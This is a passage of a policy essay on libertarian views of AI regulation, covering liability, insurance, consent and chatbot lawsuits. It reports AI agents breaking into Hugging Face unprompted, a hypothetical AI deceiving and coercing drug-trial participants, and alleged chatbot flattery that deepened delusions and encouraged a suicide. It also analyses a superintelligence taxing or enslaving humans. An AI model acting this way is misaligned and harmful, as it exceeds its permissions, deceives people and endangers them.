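Weil would have juries estimate the danger directly. In his example, an AI running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 in harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. But the jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which no company could pay for. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss. The developer therefore pays for the risk of catastrophe while it still has the money and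 the courts still work.

Current American law makes such awards difficult. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before allowing punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual loss. Here the award would be 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Rothbard would have objected to the whole idea, because the developer would be paying for injuries that never happened.

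Weil's scheme works only if smaller accidents come first. Suppose one in ten deployments as dangerous as the drug-trial system leads to a lawsuit. A developer that expects a $2 billion award if it is sued will count the risk as costing $200 million. To make it count the full $2 billion, courts would have to award $20 billion, which is more than current insurance covers and more than many firms own. The rarer the smaller accidents are, the larger the award has to be, until the developer is again unable to pay it. Weil acknowledges that liability doesn't work well if such accidents are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. He also admits that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents might do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer could fix the errors that exposed an AI's misbehavior without changing the AI's goals.

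Yudkowsky expects that the builders of superintelligence might get no second try, so he has more reason than Weil to worry about a first accident that leaves no chance to recover. He still said he could see Hanson's version helping if it applied worldwide. Weil told Filan that if a system looks safe given everything anyone could know and then kills everyone, no policy short of an outright ban would have prevented it.

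### Insurers as inspectors

Both Hanson and Weil want developers to carry insurance. Hanson wants this because the harm may exceed what a developer owns, and Weil adds that a developer may be overconfident. An insurer is likely to be more cautious because it loses money when it underestimates a danger. But insurance also gives developers less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

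*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall despite moral hazard. Insurers can charge careless clients more, leave them to bear part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. In some industries they have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. In others they have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout concludes that insurers can add the most where other pressures for safety are weak. Insurance adds little when a product hurts its buyers, the first tier of Yudkowsky's rule, because they stop buying it. It can do more for the bystanders in the second and third tiers, who have no purchases to withhold.

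Trout finds several such weaknesses among AI developers, including a race for customers and overconfident founders. He thinks the best way to insure the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude would be through one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Such an insurer would not arise by itself, so the law would have to require developers to buy this cover and forbid them to meet the requirement through an insurer owned by a single company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not pay for the research.

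Libertarians may be uncomfortable with this result. Someone who chose liability to avoid a regulator would end up with a legally required monopoly insurer that inspects laboratories and decides which may operate. Unlike a government agency, though, the insurer would lose its own money if it were too lax.

Even this insurer would have little reason to care about extinction. If its policies stop at $10 billion, a $10 billion accident and a $10 trillion one cost it the same, and extinction costs it nothing in claims. Experts at an October 2026 panel that Keith covered discussed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. The Act requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits what they owe. The experts noted that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same flaws. A shared flaw can bring many claims at once, and pooling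 is least able to handle claims that arrive together. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because the limit would relieve developers of the largest losses.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Liability became a political cause in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the leading companies to slow down. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that the companies could do so without anyone's permission. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that they already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He accused them of wanting a government approval process to replace that liability.

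Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, also wanted liability instead of new regulation. CNA's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* reports his warning that OpenAI and Anthropic, in which he is a small investor, were promoting rules that could produce an "oligopoly". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar case to Congress for liability.

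The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that developers should pay for the damage they do, but he denied that this was a reason to reject regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) points to commercial aviation, which has both liability and regulation. He also quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who noted that the liability plan assumes Congress can pass new laws for AI or that someone can work out how the old ones apply. When Senator Josh Hawley asked Marcus at a 2023 hearing why people could not simply sue, Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing laws have gaps.

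The Hugging Face break-in exposed one of these gaps. If an OpenAI employee had done it as part of the job, OpenAI would have been liable as the employer. But an AI is not an employee and has no legal duties, as Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* The main American hacking law also requires intent, which is hard to establish when no human meant the attack to happen. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for and leave nobody legally responsible.

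Marcus is right that the choice is a false one, at least for AI agents. A legislature has to decide whether a developer, a customer or nobody pays for what an agent does, and any decision will affect how companies behave. In Congress, a bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Lori Trahan's draft would make them liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The European Union has already chosen strict liability for products, under rules that start on 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

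Not all libertarians want developers to pay. Hawley set out his plan in the *Washington Post* in late September, and on 5 October the newspaper printed a letter on the subject, *Who Should Be Held Liable When AI Causes Harm?*, from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In an earlier Cato piece, *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, Solowey (2024) opposed a bill that would have held the makers of AI tools responsible when users broke financial law. He called the bill's approach a lazy way out that ignored economics and the law's usual concern with what a defendant knew or could have foreseen. His view is close to Rothbard's on car exhaust, that the driver should pay rather than the manufacturer.

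The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objects that damages are a form of regulation because courts impose them. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to edible mushrooms. An American appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because the threat of such suits could discourage people from writing useful books. FIRE expects developers who face broad liability to stop their chatbots from answering practical questions about health or household repairs. That risk is a good reason to treat an AI's advice differently from its actions, but it does little to excuse a developer whose AI has broken into someone's servers.

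Liability is also hard to enforce across borders. An American court can't easily make a Chinese laboratory pay damages, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Weil suggests a treaty under which the two countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he concedes that it may not be feasible.

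## Libertarians who oppose rules for AI, and those who make one exception

Some libertarians would let courts make an AI company pay for damage it has done, but they object to rules about what it may build. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for decades for "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try out a new technology without first asking an official. In the institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasts this with the "mother, may I" approach of the precautionary principle, which requires inventors to satisfy the authorities that something is safe before they release it.

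Thierer's position is less absolute than the slogan. His draft for a longer study, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), compares the two approaches to a green and a red light and grants that many hybrids lie between them. He is mainly concerned with which approach the law takes as its default. *The high price of regulating AI*, in the Washington Examiner, summarises his view that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, he would limit government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging "soft law", such as industry standards that carry no legal penalty.

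Thierer's test is compatible with Yudkowsky's three-tier rule. Yudkowsky considers how far a harm would reach, while Thierer considers how soon and how clearly it would come, so someone could accept both and regulate a factory that is poisoning a river today. The two men disagree about superintelligence. If a threat counts as concrete only once it has hurt people, a technology that might kill everyone the first time it fails could never meet Thierer's test in time to be regulated.

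### Doubts about the danger

In a September article for the Cato Institute, *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) argued that people have found better ways to handle worries about technology than shutting innovation down. Two weeks later, in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, also for Cato, Schlott (2026) described herself as "pretty libertarian" and suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate" about an issue. A worry's sudden popularity is a sensible reason to slow down before passing a law, but it is poor evidence that the worry is wrong.

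Better support for their doubts comes from outside the libertarian movement. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) responds by citing Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Vermeer thinks such figures are closer to prophecies than to forecasts because each depends on "critical untestable assumptions" about the steps that lead to extinction. He and his colleagues examined three possible routes: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but found that all three required human action and that anyone attempting one would face serious obstacles.

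Nobody can test these forecasts in advance, as Vermeer says, but nobody can test the prediction that humans will stay in control either. Since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to, it has also been less clear that AI needs a human to start the trouble. The *Los Angeles Times* commentary blames such incidents on developers who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. Even if that is true, developers may be just as careless with far more capable systems.

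People who call the danger speculative can accept the whole three-tier rule, including that a harm reaching every country would be a matter for a treaty, and still deny that AI is likely to cause such a harm. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours markets, would regulate only to correct a demonstrated market failure, with a tool that fits the failure, and only if the benefits exceed the costs. It also sees value in waiting, since officials will know more about AI later. That is a good argument when a mistake can be corrected afterwards, but if the mistake might be extinction, delaying the development of AI preserves more options than delaying regulation.

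### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules often argue that existing law already covers the real harms. Someone who uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner commits fraud, just as he would if he used a telephone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, challenges the common belief that lawmaking must keep pace with fast technical change, and concludes that protecting the future from the law matters more than future-proofing the law.

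This claim fits the first two tiers well, because it accepts that the law should protect customers from deception and bystanders from injury. But it holds only if old laws still work when AI changes what people can do. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave a counterexample in a March 2026 interview with Persuasion. American officials generally need a warrant to tap a citizen's phone, but they can often buy personal data from companies and analyse it, and the relevant national security laws don't count that analysis as surveillance. In the past, cost protected most people, because no agency would pay an analyst to follow an ordinary family. If AI gives the government the equivalent of millions of analysts, it can follow nearly everybody without any change in the law.

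Existing laws protect even less against harm from abroad. An American fraud statute cannot stop a laboratory in another country from training a dangerous system. Someone who relies on existing law must therefore believe that no such system will be built, or that nothing can be done about it.

### What delay costs and whom it protects

Delaying a technology also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* builds on Thierer's work to argue that regulating AI will make people poorer. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in May 2026, describes an 1889 cartoon of a lineman burning to death in a tangle of electric wires. The danger was real, but a moratorium on electricity would have done far more harm than the wires did.

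The strength of this argument depends on the numbers. Suppose AI would find treatments that save 10 million lives a year, about a sixth of all deaths worldwide, and a rule delays them by two years. Then 20 million people die who would have been saved. Since about eight billion people are alive, the rule still prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. If the treatments would save only 10,000 people a year, a reduction of more than one in 400,000 is enough. Anyone who opposes the rule because of deaths from delay therefore needs to believe that the risk of extinction is very small, or that the rule would do little to reduce it. The linemen's deaths did not put the rest of humanity at risk, so the case of electricity doesn't help us judge either claim.

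These losses belong on the balance sheet that Friedman wanted governments to draw up, whichever government is responsible, but they are not an objection to the three-tier rule itself. A treaty organisation that counted deaths from AI but ignored deaths from the lack of it would make the same mistake as the downstream town that ignored the chemical plant's benefits.

Early regulation may also entrench the firms best able to comply and keep out newcomers and their inventions, according to an article in Lawfare. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for one that takes in $10 million. Differences between state laws can raise the cost further. More than 20 states have broad privacy laws, and Huddleston, quoted in Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), points out that a business may be unable to satisfy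 them all by following the strictest, because the laws are built on different models. Thierer, in testimony on *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, told a House subcommittee that American developers risked being caught between European rules and those of states such as California.

Legislators can exempt small firms, as Utah's failed bill would have done for its heaviest duties. That addresses the cost of compliance, but not the suspicion that large companies will help write the rules. Of these claims, the suspicion comes closest to a rejection of the three-tier rule, because a captured regulator will favour the same companies at any level of government, and under a treaty their competitors could not escape by moving abroad.

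### The state as the more dangerous user

*Reason* goes furthest, arguing that people should fear the government more than any other user of AI. Its main example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted a promise that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and kill people without human involvement. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a threat to its supply chain, which would have forced major firms to stop doing business with Anthropic. A federal judge later ruled in Anthropic's favor.

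*Reason* also argues that a moratorium would give America's rivals an advantage. Yudkowsky would agree that a moratorium in one country fails, but he takes this as a reason for a treaty. *Reason* would object to a treaty too, because any authority able to stop AI worldwide would need great power over the technology, and the magazine considers government control of AI dangerous in itself. This objection directly rejects the third tier, and it would apply even if everyone agreed that the harm was real and crossed every border.

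*Reason* proposes that developers train their models to respect liberty and human life. It takes the idea from privacy activists such as Edward Snowden, who want technology that officials cannot abuse even if they try. The example is encryption, since a government cannot read a well-encrypted message merely by passing a law. Training gives much weaker protection, because whoever controls a model can usually train it further, and a government could build its own model with other values. The plan also assumes that developers know how to give a very capable AI the values they intend. At present they don't, and if they did, much of the danger Yudkowsky describes would disappear.

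### Whether a superintelligence would have reasons to spare us

An AI that nobody has trained to respect liberty might still benefit from leaving people alive. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) makes the pessimistic assumption that a superintelligence gives human welfare no weight and wants something humans own, such as zinc for making paperclips. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that it will still take the most efficient route to its goal. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't escape from it, and it cares too little about the future.

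If humans can punish theft, and would rather do so than accept the loss, the AI will buy the zinc it needs instead of stealing it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. Each AI then has a reason not to take everything, much as the towns in Tiebout's model had to compete for residents.

If a single AI rules everywhere, Thompson expects it to tax people rather than strip them of all they have, because people who lose everything stop producing. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year from its discouraged subjects, and T what it could collect every year in tax. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It will choose to tax if

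δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax if δ is at least two thirds. With δ at 0.9, taxing forever is worth 400 to it today, while taking everything at once is worth 190. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be patient because a digital system has no natural lifespan.

He also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays in advance for more. The AI will pay if it is patient enough and trade is worth more to it than ignoring humans.

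The argument depends on humans remaining useful. Thompson assumes that s is smaller than T, so the AI loses income when it ruins its subjects. But a superintelligence might replace them with machines and run the mines itself. If that made s equal to 60 in the example, taking everything would bring 100 in the first year and 60 in every later year, while taxation would bring 40 a year. A more patient AI would then be more willing to get rid of people, because it would value the later years more highly.

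Thompson replies with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might be an excellent miner and still prefer to spend its computing power on interstellar engineering, leaving the zinc to humans. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but most owners stopped keeping them because their work was no longer worth the cost of feed and stabling. Humans also take up land and energy that an AI might want for something else.

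Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, as a factory harms its neighbours. He suggests that humanity could bribe it to stop, and that people would try harder to find the money if the harm were worse. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

Even Thompson's hopeful cases would offer a libertarian little comfort. He describes the monopolist AI as a "rational autocrat" and accepts that it might enslave people and give them food and medical care only as far as this raised their output. On Rothbard's principles, a machine that taxed or owned the whole human race would be the greatest aggressor in history, and people would be entitled to resist it. Thompson's best outcome for humans also relies on a government strong enough to punish the AI. His paper therefore gives some reason to think extinction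 less likely, but very little reason to leave the builders of such a machine alone.

### Ball's exception for catastrophic misuse

Ball shares most of the opponents' views. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a spring 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, he describes himself as a classical liberal in his thinking and a conservative in his affections. He opposes new laws on discrimination, addiction or pricing by algorithms, and he especially dislikes letting judges and juries second-guess how developers design their systems. He rejects pauses and bans on AI development. He expects existing law and private improvisation to settle most everyday problems, although he thinks much existing law is bad and would gladly repeal large parts of it.

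Ball's one exception is for "catastrophic risks", by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants and, probably before long, attacks with biological weapons. He explicitly leaves out the possibility that an AI might itself want to kill or enslave humanity, which is the case for which Yudkowsky wants a treaty.

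In a comment under the essay on Hyperdimensional, Congressman Beyer asked Ball why he doubted existential risk, and Ball gave several reasons. He thinks researchers have made more progress than many expected in getting AI to do what people intend, and that intelligence is very useful but limited in what it can achieve. His most original reason resembles Hayek's argument against central planning. He argues that knowledge is scattered and its owners guard it. A chipmaker, for example, will insist that its AI agents never share its data with a competitor, so developers and customers will both monitor what each agent knows.

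Scattered knowledge would limit an agent that respects its permissions, but it may be less of a barrier than Ball hopes, because the models that broke into Hugging Face went looking for answers that nobody had agreed to give them. Ball also concedes that an AI might design a bioweapon able to wipe out humanity. He would address that danger with the strong biosecurity he already supports, so his exception does cover at least one route to extinction.

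Ball's four reasons for letting the state deal with catastrophic misuse include the amount of death and destruction it could cause. He also considers national defence one of the state's main purposes, as do classical liberals and minimal-state libertarians. His economic reason is Shavell's problem of the judgment-proof firm. Ball imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company could cover at most 16 percent of the loss. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market. That would raise the share to 35 percent if the stock kept its value after the attack.

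Ball thinks his last reason may be the most important. He expects that once AI models can serve as weapons, national security agencies will not ignore them. He fears that officials will try to keep the best models for themselves, giving the government an unprecedented tool of tyranny and depriving everyone else of the benefits. He complains that libertarians have mostly responded by denying that the catastrophic risks exist, which he thinks will at best gain them a little time "before Leviathan wakes". (Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state.) He would rather have people who distrust the state define its role early and narrowly.

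Ball and *Reason* both see the state as a danger, but they reach opposite conclusions about regulation. *Reason* concludes that the state should have no part in controlling AI. Ball thinks the state will get involved anyway, and that a limited rule is therefore the best available defence against an unlimited one.

### Private bodies between the state and the developers

Ball wants private institutions to stand between the government and the leading AI companies and to restrain the government's desire for power. He borrows a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference". Cowen thinks this interference should improve safety somewhat and give governments some control, along with "the feeling of control", but not too much of it. The feeling matters because officials who believe they are in control are less likely to seize the whole technology.

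In one design for such bodies, the government sets safety goals and licenses private groups, called independent verification organisations, to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies choose whether to take part, and those that pass gain a better reputation and sometimes protection from lawsuits. Like the specialised insurer that Trout proposed, these organisations would inspect developers without being government agencies.

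In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to a post by Ball, Kristian Stout doubts that this keeps the state at a distance. The inspectors would need the state's backing for their licences, their access to companies' systems, and their power to demand information and withdraw certificates. They would also depend on fees from the companies they inspect, as credit-rating agencies did on fees from the firms whose securities they rated. Stout prefers clear rules against particular kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks for customers who want the most dangerous capabilities. He would rely heavily on many people having defensive AI, and worries that a few licensed inspectors would slow its spread.

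Another critic, a reader of Ball's essay, called Cowen's phrase too vague to mean anything and argued that controlling AI amounts to controlling information. He suspected that even modest rules would in effect outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run, and leave a few large companies controlling access to AI. This is a serious difficulty for Ball, because no inspector can supervise every copy of a downloaded model. A rule against catastrophic misuse must therefore either exempt open models and miss some of the danger, or restrict their release and no longer be narrow.

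Opponents would probably also reply that even a narrow exception will grow. In a 2026 article for the *Washington Examiner*, Londoño warns that if the Trump administration gives up its light-touch approach now, it will probably impose harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. Every new model is more capable in some way, so there will always be a new reason to tighten the rules. Friedman made the same complaint about neighborhood effects, and Ball can hardly dismiss it, since he compares regulation to brush that builds up in a forest until someone burns it. One remedy is an expiry date, which the International Center for Law & Economics wants in every new AI rule. Legislators would then have to vote again to keep a rule, though after a frightening incident they may well vote for more regulation.

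Londoño also wants the government to do something. In his November article for Cato, after the Democrats won Congress, he saw a chance for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns". His disagreement with Ball is therefore partly about how officials would behave if libertarians refused to offer them any rule. By August 2026, Leicht could already list, in *Locked Down*, American officials who were limiting access to the strongest models and moving control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies, although Congress had passed no law setting up such a system. This supports Ball's prediction that the state will act anyway. It gives less support to Ball's remedy, because officials who can already restrict a model on their own authority have little need for a private body.

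## Who has accepted the risk

Ball, Thierer and Yudkowsky disagree about AI, but all three would generally let an adult risk his own life, so what counts as accepting a risk matters a great deal. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, sets a demanding standard for medical research. The person must be legally able to consent, free to refuse, and well enough informed to understand the hazards. Philosophers usually call these conditions competence, choice and knowledge. The Code also lets the person end the experiment if he feels unable to go on.

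A person can accept a risk without knowing the odds. A patient trying a new drug can accept the risk of side effects that nobody has discovered yet, provided the doctors admit they are still looking for them. If they tell him the drug is safe when they don't know that, he has not accepted the risk, even if the drug turns out to be harmless. Similarly, AI developers often can't predict what their models will do. They can still get valid consent from customers, but only if they are honest about how little they know.

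### What chatbot users know

By the end of November 2026, the attorneys general of at least twelve US states had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June, followed by eight states on 14 October, Texas later that month, and California and Oregon in November. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, about a product that gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted violence or suicide. Florida also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

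If these allegations are true, many customers did not know what risks they were taking, and Yudkowsky's hands-off rule does not protect the company. Rothbard might well agree, since he counted fraud as an invasion of property. A libertarian can therefore support this part of the suits while opposing every law written specifically for AI.

OpenAI could answer that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. That is a reasonable defence against the states' complaint about poor tax advice. It is much weaker when the risk is that weeks of flattering conversation will deepen a delusion, because few customers would have thought of that when they signed up.

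Children may not be competent to accept a risk themselves. OpenAI bars children under 13 and requires parental consent for users aged 13 to 17, according to Khaleej Times' *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026). But according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), Oregon's complaint alleges that until August 2026 anyone over 13 could sign up with a phone number or email address without confirming that a parent had agreed, and that younger children could open accounts without proving their age. If Oregon is right, OpenAI required parental consent but could not tell whether parents had given it.

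One plaintiff in a separate class action is a 12-year-old girl from Hawaii who told ChatGPT her age. According to 24tv.ua's Ukrainian report *OpenAI звинуватили у використанні "страхів, надій та секретів" дітей для навчання ШІ*, the chatbot allegedly kept discussing her emotional problems and the meals she skipped, and called her brave. The suit seeks compensation for the use of children's private information to train AI. Her lawyer argues that children cannot waive their rights without a parent's consent.

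Mill would have accepted that argument, since he applied his principle only to adults. He said that bystanders should let a man cross a dangerous bridge, but he also made an exception for anyone delirious or too agitated to think. This exception covers some adults who use chatbots. According to Oregon's complaint, a 23-year-old told ChatGPT about his suicide note and received encouragement before he killed himself. He was old enough to accept the ordinary risks of a chatbot, but Mill would hardly have considered him a competent judge of his own interests that night.

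Oregon also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to hook people with humanlike speech and flattery, which bears on whether users freely accepted the risk. Libertarians don't usually think that a habit cancels consent, or they would have to treat every smoker as a victim. But people who start smoking today have heard that cigarettes are addictive, while someone who began using a chatbot for homework may have had no such warning. The claim that users didn't choose freely therefore depends largely on what they knew at the start.

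OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that no system can be perfect. It wants rules for the whole industry, according to its statement in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In January it began estimating users' ages. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which limits sensitive content for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system judges to be under 18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). Some of the states' evidence may predate that launch, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

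Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for children, tested the teen version of ChatGPT with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25 percent of them, ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or other source of help. OpenAI disputes the group's methods and says that some tests may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain a missing alert to a parent, but it is less clear how it would explain a missing hotline number. Even perfect safeguards, though they would make the product safer, would not be evidence that a parent had agreed to the remaining danger.

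Texas wants a court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to require age verification and parental consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. It also wants an independent evaluator to approve every new model before Texans can use it. Requiring parental consent follows from the ordinary conditions of consent. Requiring an evaluator's approval does not, because it would restrict adults who understand the danger and want the product anyway, much as requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale of poison would have restricted Mill's buyers.

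Some of the people these lawsuits concern were never customers. Oregon connects ChatGPT with a February 2026 attack on a school in British Columbia, in which five children and a teacher died. California sued over the break-in at Hugging Face and calls OpenAI a public nuisance, in the legal sense of something that endangers the community at large. OpenAI answers, in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that California has singled OpenAI out. That may be unfair to OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face accepted the risk. A single product can belong to all three of Yudkowsky's tiers, and a customer who agrees to the terms of service doesn't accept the risk on anyone else's behalf.

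### Smoke in a bar

Yudkowsky uses cigarette smoke as an example of a danger to bystanders, but the people in a smoky bar chose to walk in. The law professor Thomas Lambert argued in *The Case Against Smoking Bans* (2006) that this choice makes bar smoke different from factory smoke. The bar's owner controls the air and bears much of the cost of allowing smoke, because he loses money if it drives guests away and has to pay his staff more if they dislike it. By this reasoning, a smoky bar belongs in the first tier, with the fast motorcycle.

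How much risk the guests and staff are accepting depends on how harmful the smoke is. Hackshaw, Law and Wald (1997), in *The Accumulated Evidence on Lung Cancer and Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, pooled 37 studies and found that non-smokers who lived with a smoker had a 24 percent higher risk of lung cancer than non-smokers who didn't. If 12 in every 100,000 non-smokers would otherwise die of it each year, that means about three more deaths. Enstrom and Kabat (2003) found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and death from lung cancer or heart disease among Californians who had never smoked. But the tobacco industry paid for part of their work, and a spouse's habits are a poor measure of exposure in years when people smoked almost everywhere.

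Bar staff breathe far more smoke than most guests. Eisner, Smith and Blanc (1998) examined 53 San Francisco bartenders shortly before and after California banned smoking in bars. Before the ban, 39 of them had symptoms such as coughing or wheezing, and 23 of those 39 had none afterward. The study had no comparison group and the bartenders knew about the ban, but their lung capacity also improved by about 4 percent, which is harder to attribute to their expectations.

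The evidence on heart attacks is less consistent. In Helena, Montana, Sargent, Shepard and Glantz (2004) counted 24 hospital admissions for heart attacks during six months with a smoking ban, against an average of 40 in the same months of other years. Pell and colleagues (2008) studied nine Scottish hospitals and found that admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies fell from 3,235 to 2,684, or 17 percent, after Scotland's ban. Admissions fell by only 4 percent in England, which had no ban yet. Sims and colleagues (2010) attributed a 2.4 percent fall in emergency admissions for heart attacks to England's later ban. Shetty and colleagues (2011) found no reliable fall across the United States, and showed that in samples as small as Helena's, large rises after a ban were as common as large falls. The true effect is probably much closer to the 2.4 percent estimated for England's ban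 than to the fall in Helena.

A guest who knows all this and can drink at a smoke-free bar next door has accepted the risk about as clearly as anyone does. It is harder to judge whether staff have accepted it. Suppose a smoky bar pays $1 an hour more than a smoke-free one, or $1,500 a year for someone who works 1,500 hours. A bartender who turns down the smoke-free job for the extra money has probably consented. But if every bar in town allows smoking and she can find no other work, taking the job shows only that she would rather work in smoke than be unemployed.

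Nozick would have said that a worker with one bad offer chooses freely if nobody violated her rights in leaving her with it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagines 26 men and 26 women, ranked from most to least desirable as partners. They pair off from the top until the last man can only marry the last woman or stay single. Nozick thought his choice was still voluntary, because the others had a right to marry as they did.

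The philosopher Serena Olsaretti disagrees in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). She imagines a woman who lives in a city in the middle of a desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she would die on the way, so she stays. Olsaretti argues that the woman does not stay voluntarily, whether or not anyone wronged her, because she stays only for lack of an acceptable alternative. Her account is closer to what most people mean by a free choice. However, it requires somebody to decide which alternatives are acceptable. A ban also takes the extra $1,500 away from staff who would rather have had it.

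Lambert expected the market to provide smoke-free bars wherever enough people wanted them. Scollo and colleagues (2003) reviewed 97 studies of smoke-free laws and found that none of the best-designed studies showed a loss of sales or jobs in bars and restaurants. Yet few owners had banned smoking voluntarily. One possible reason is that a single smoke-free bar loses smokers, and the friends who drink with them, to nearby bars that allow smoking, while a law that covers every bar removes that alternative.

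### Staying in a city as consent

Yudkowsky is comfortable with different local laws partly because "people can decide where to live". John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that anyone who enjoys a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on his daily wage is not really free to leave. Hume compared saying that the peasant consents by staying to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

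Someone who stays in a smoky city shows only that leaving would cost more than it is worth to them. Suppose a woman says she would pay $800 a year to avoid the smoke and expects to live there for ten more years, so that escaping it is worth $8,000 to her. If moving would cost her $20,000 in fees, lost pay and time away from her mother, she will stay even though she objects to the smoke. If moving would cost $2,000 and she still stays, we can fairly infer that the smoke bothers her less than she claims. Someone who moved in last year, knowing about the smoke, has given clearer consent than someone who was born there.

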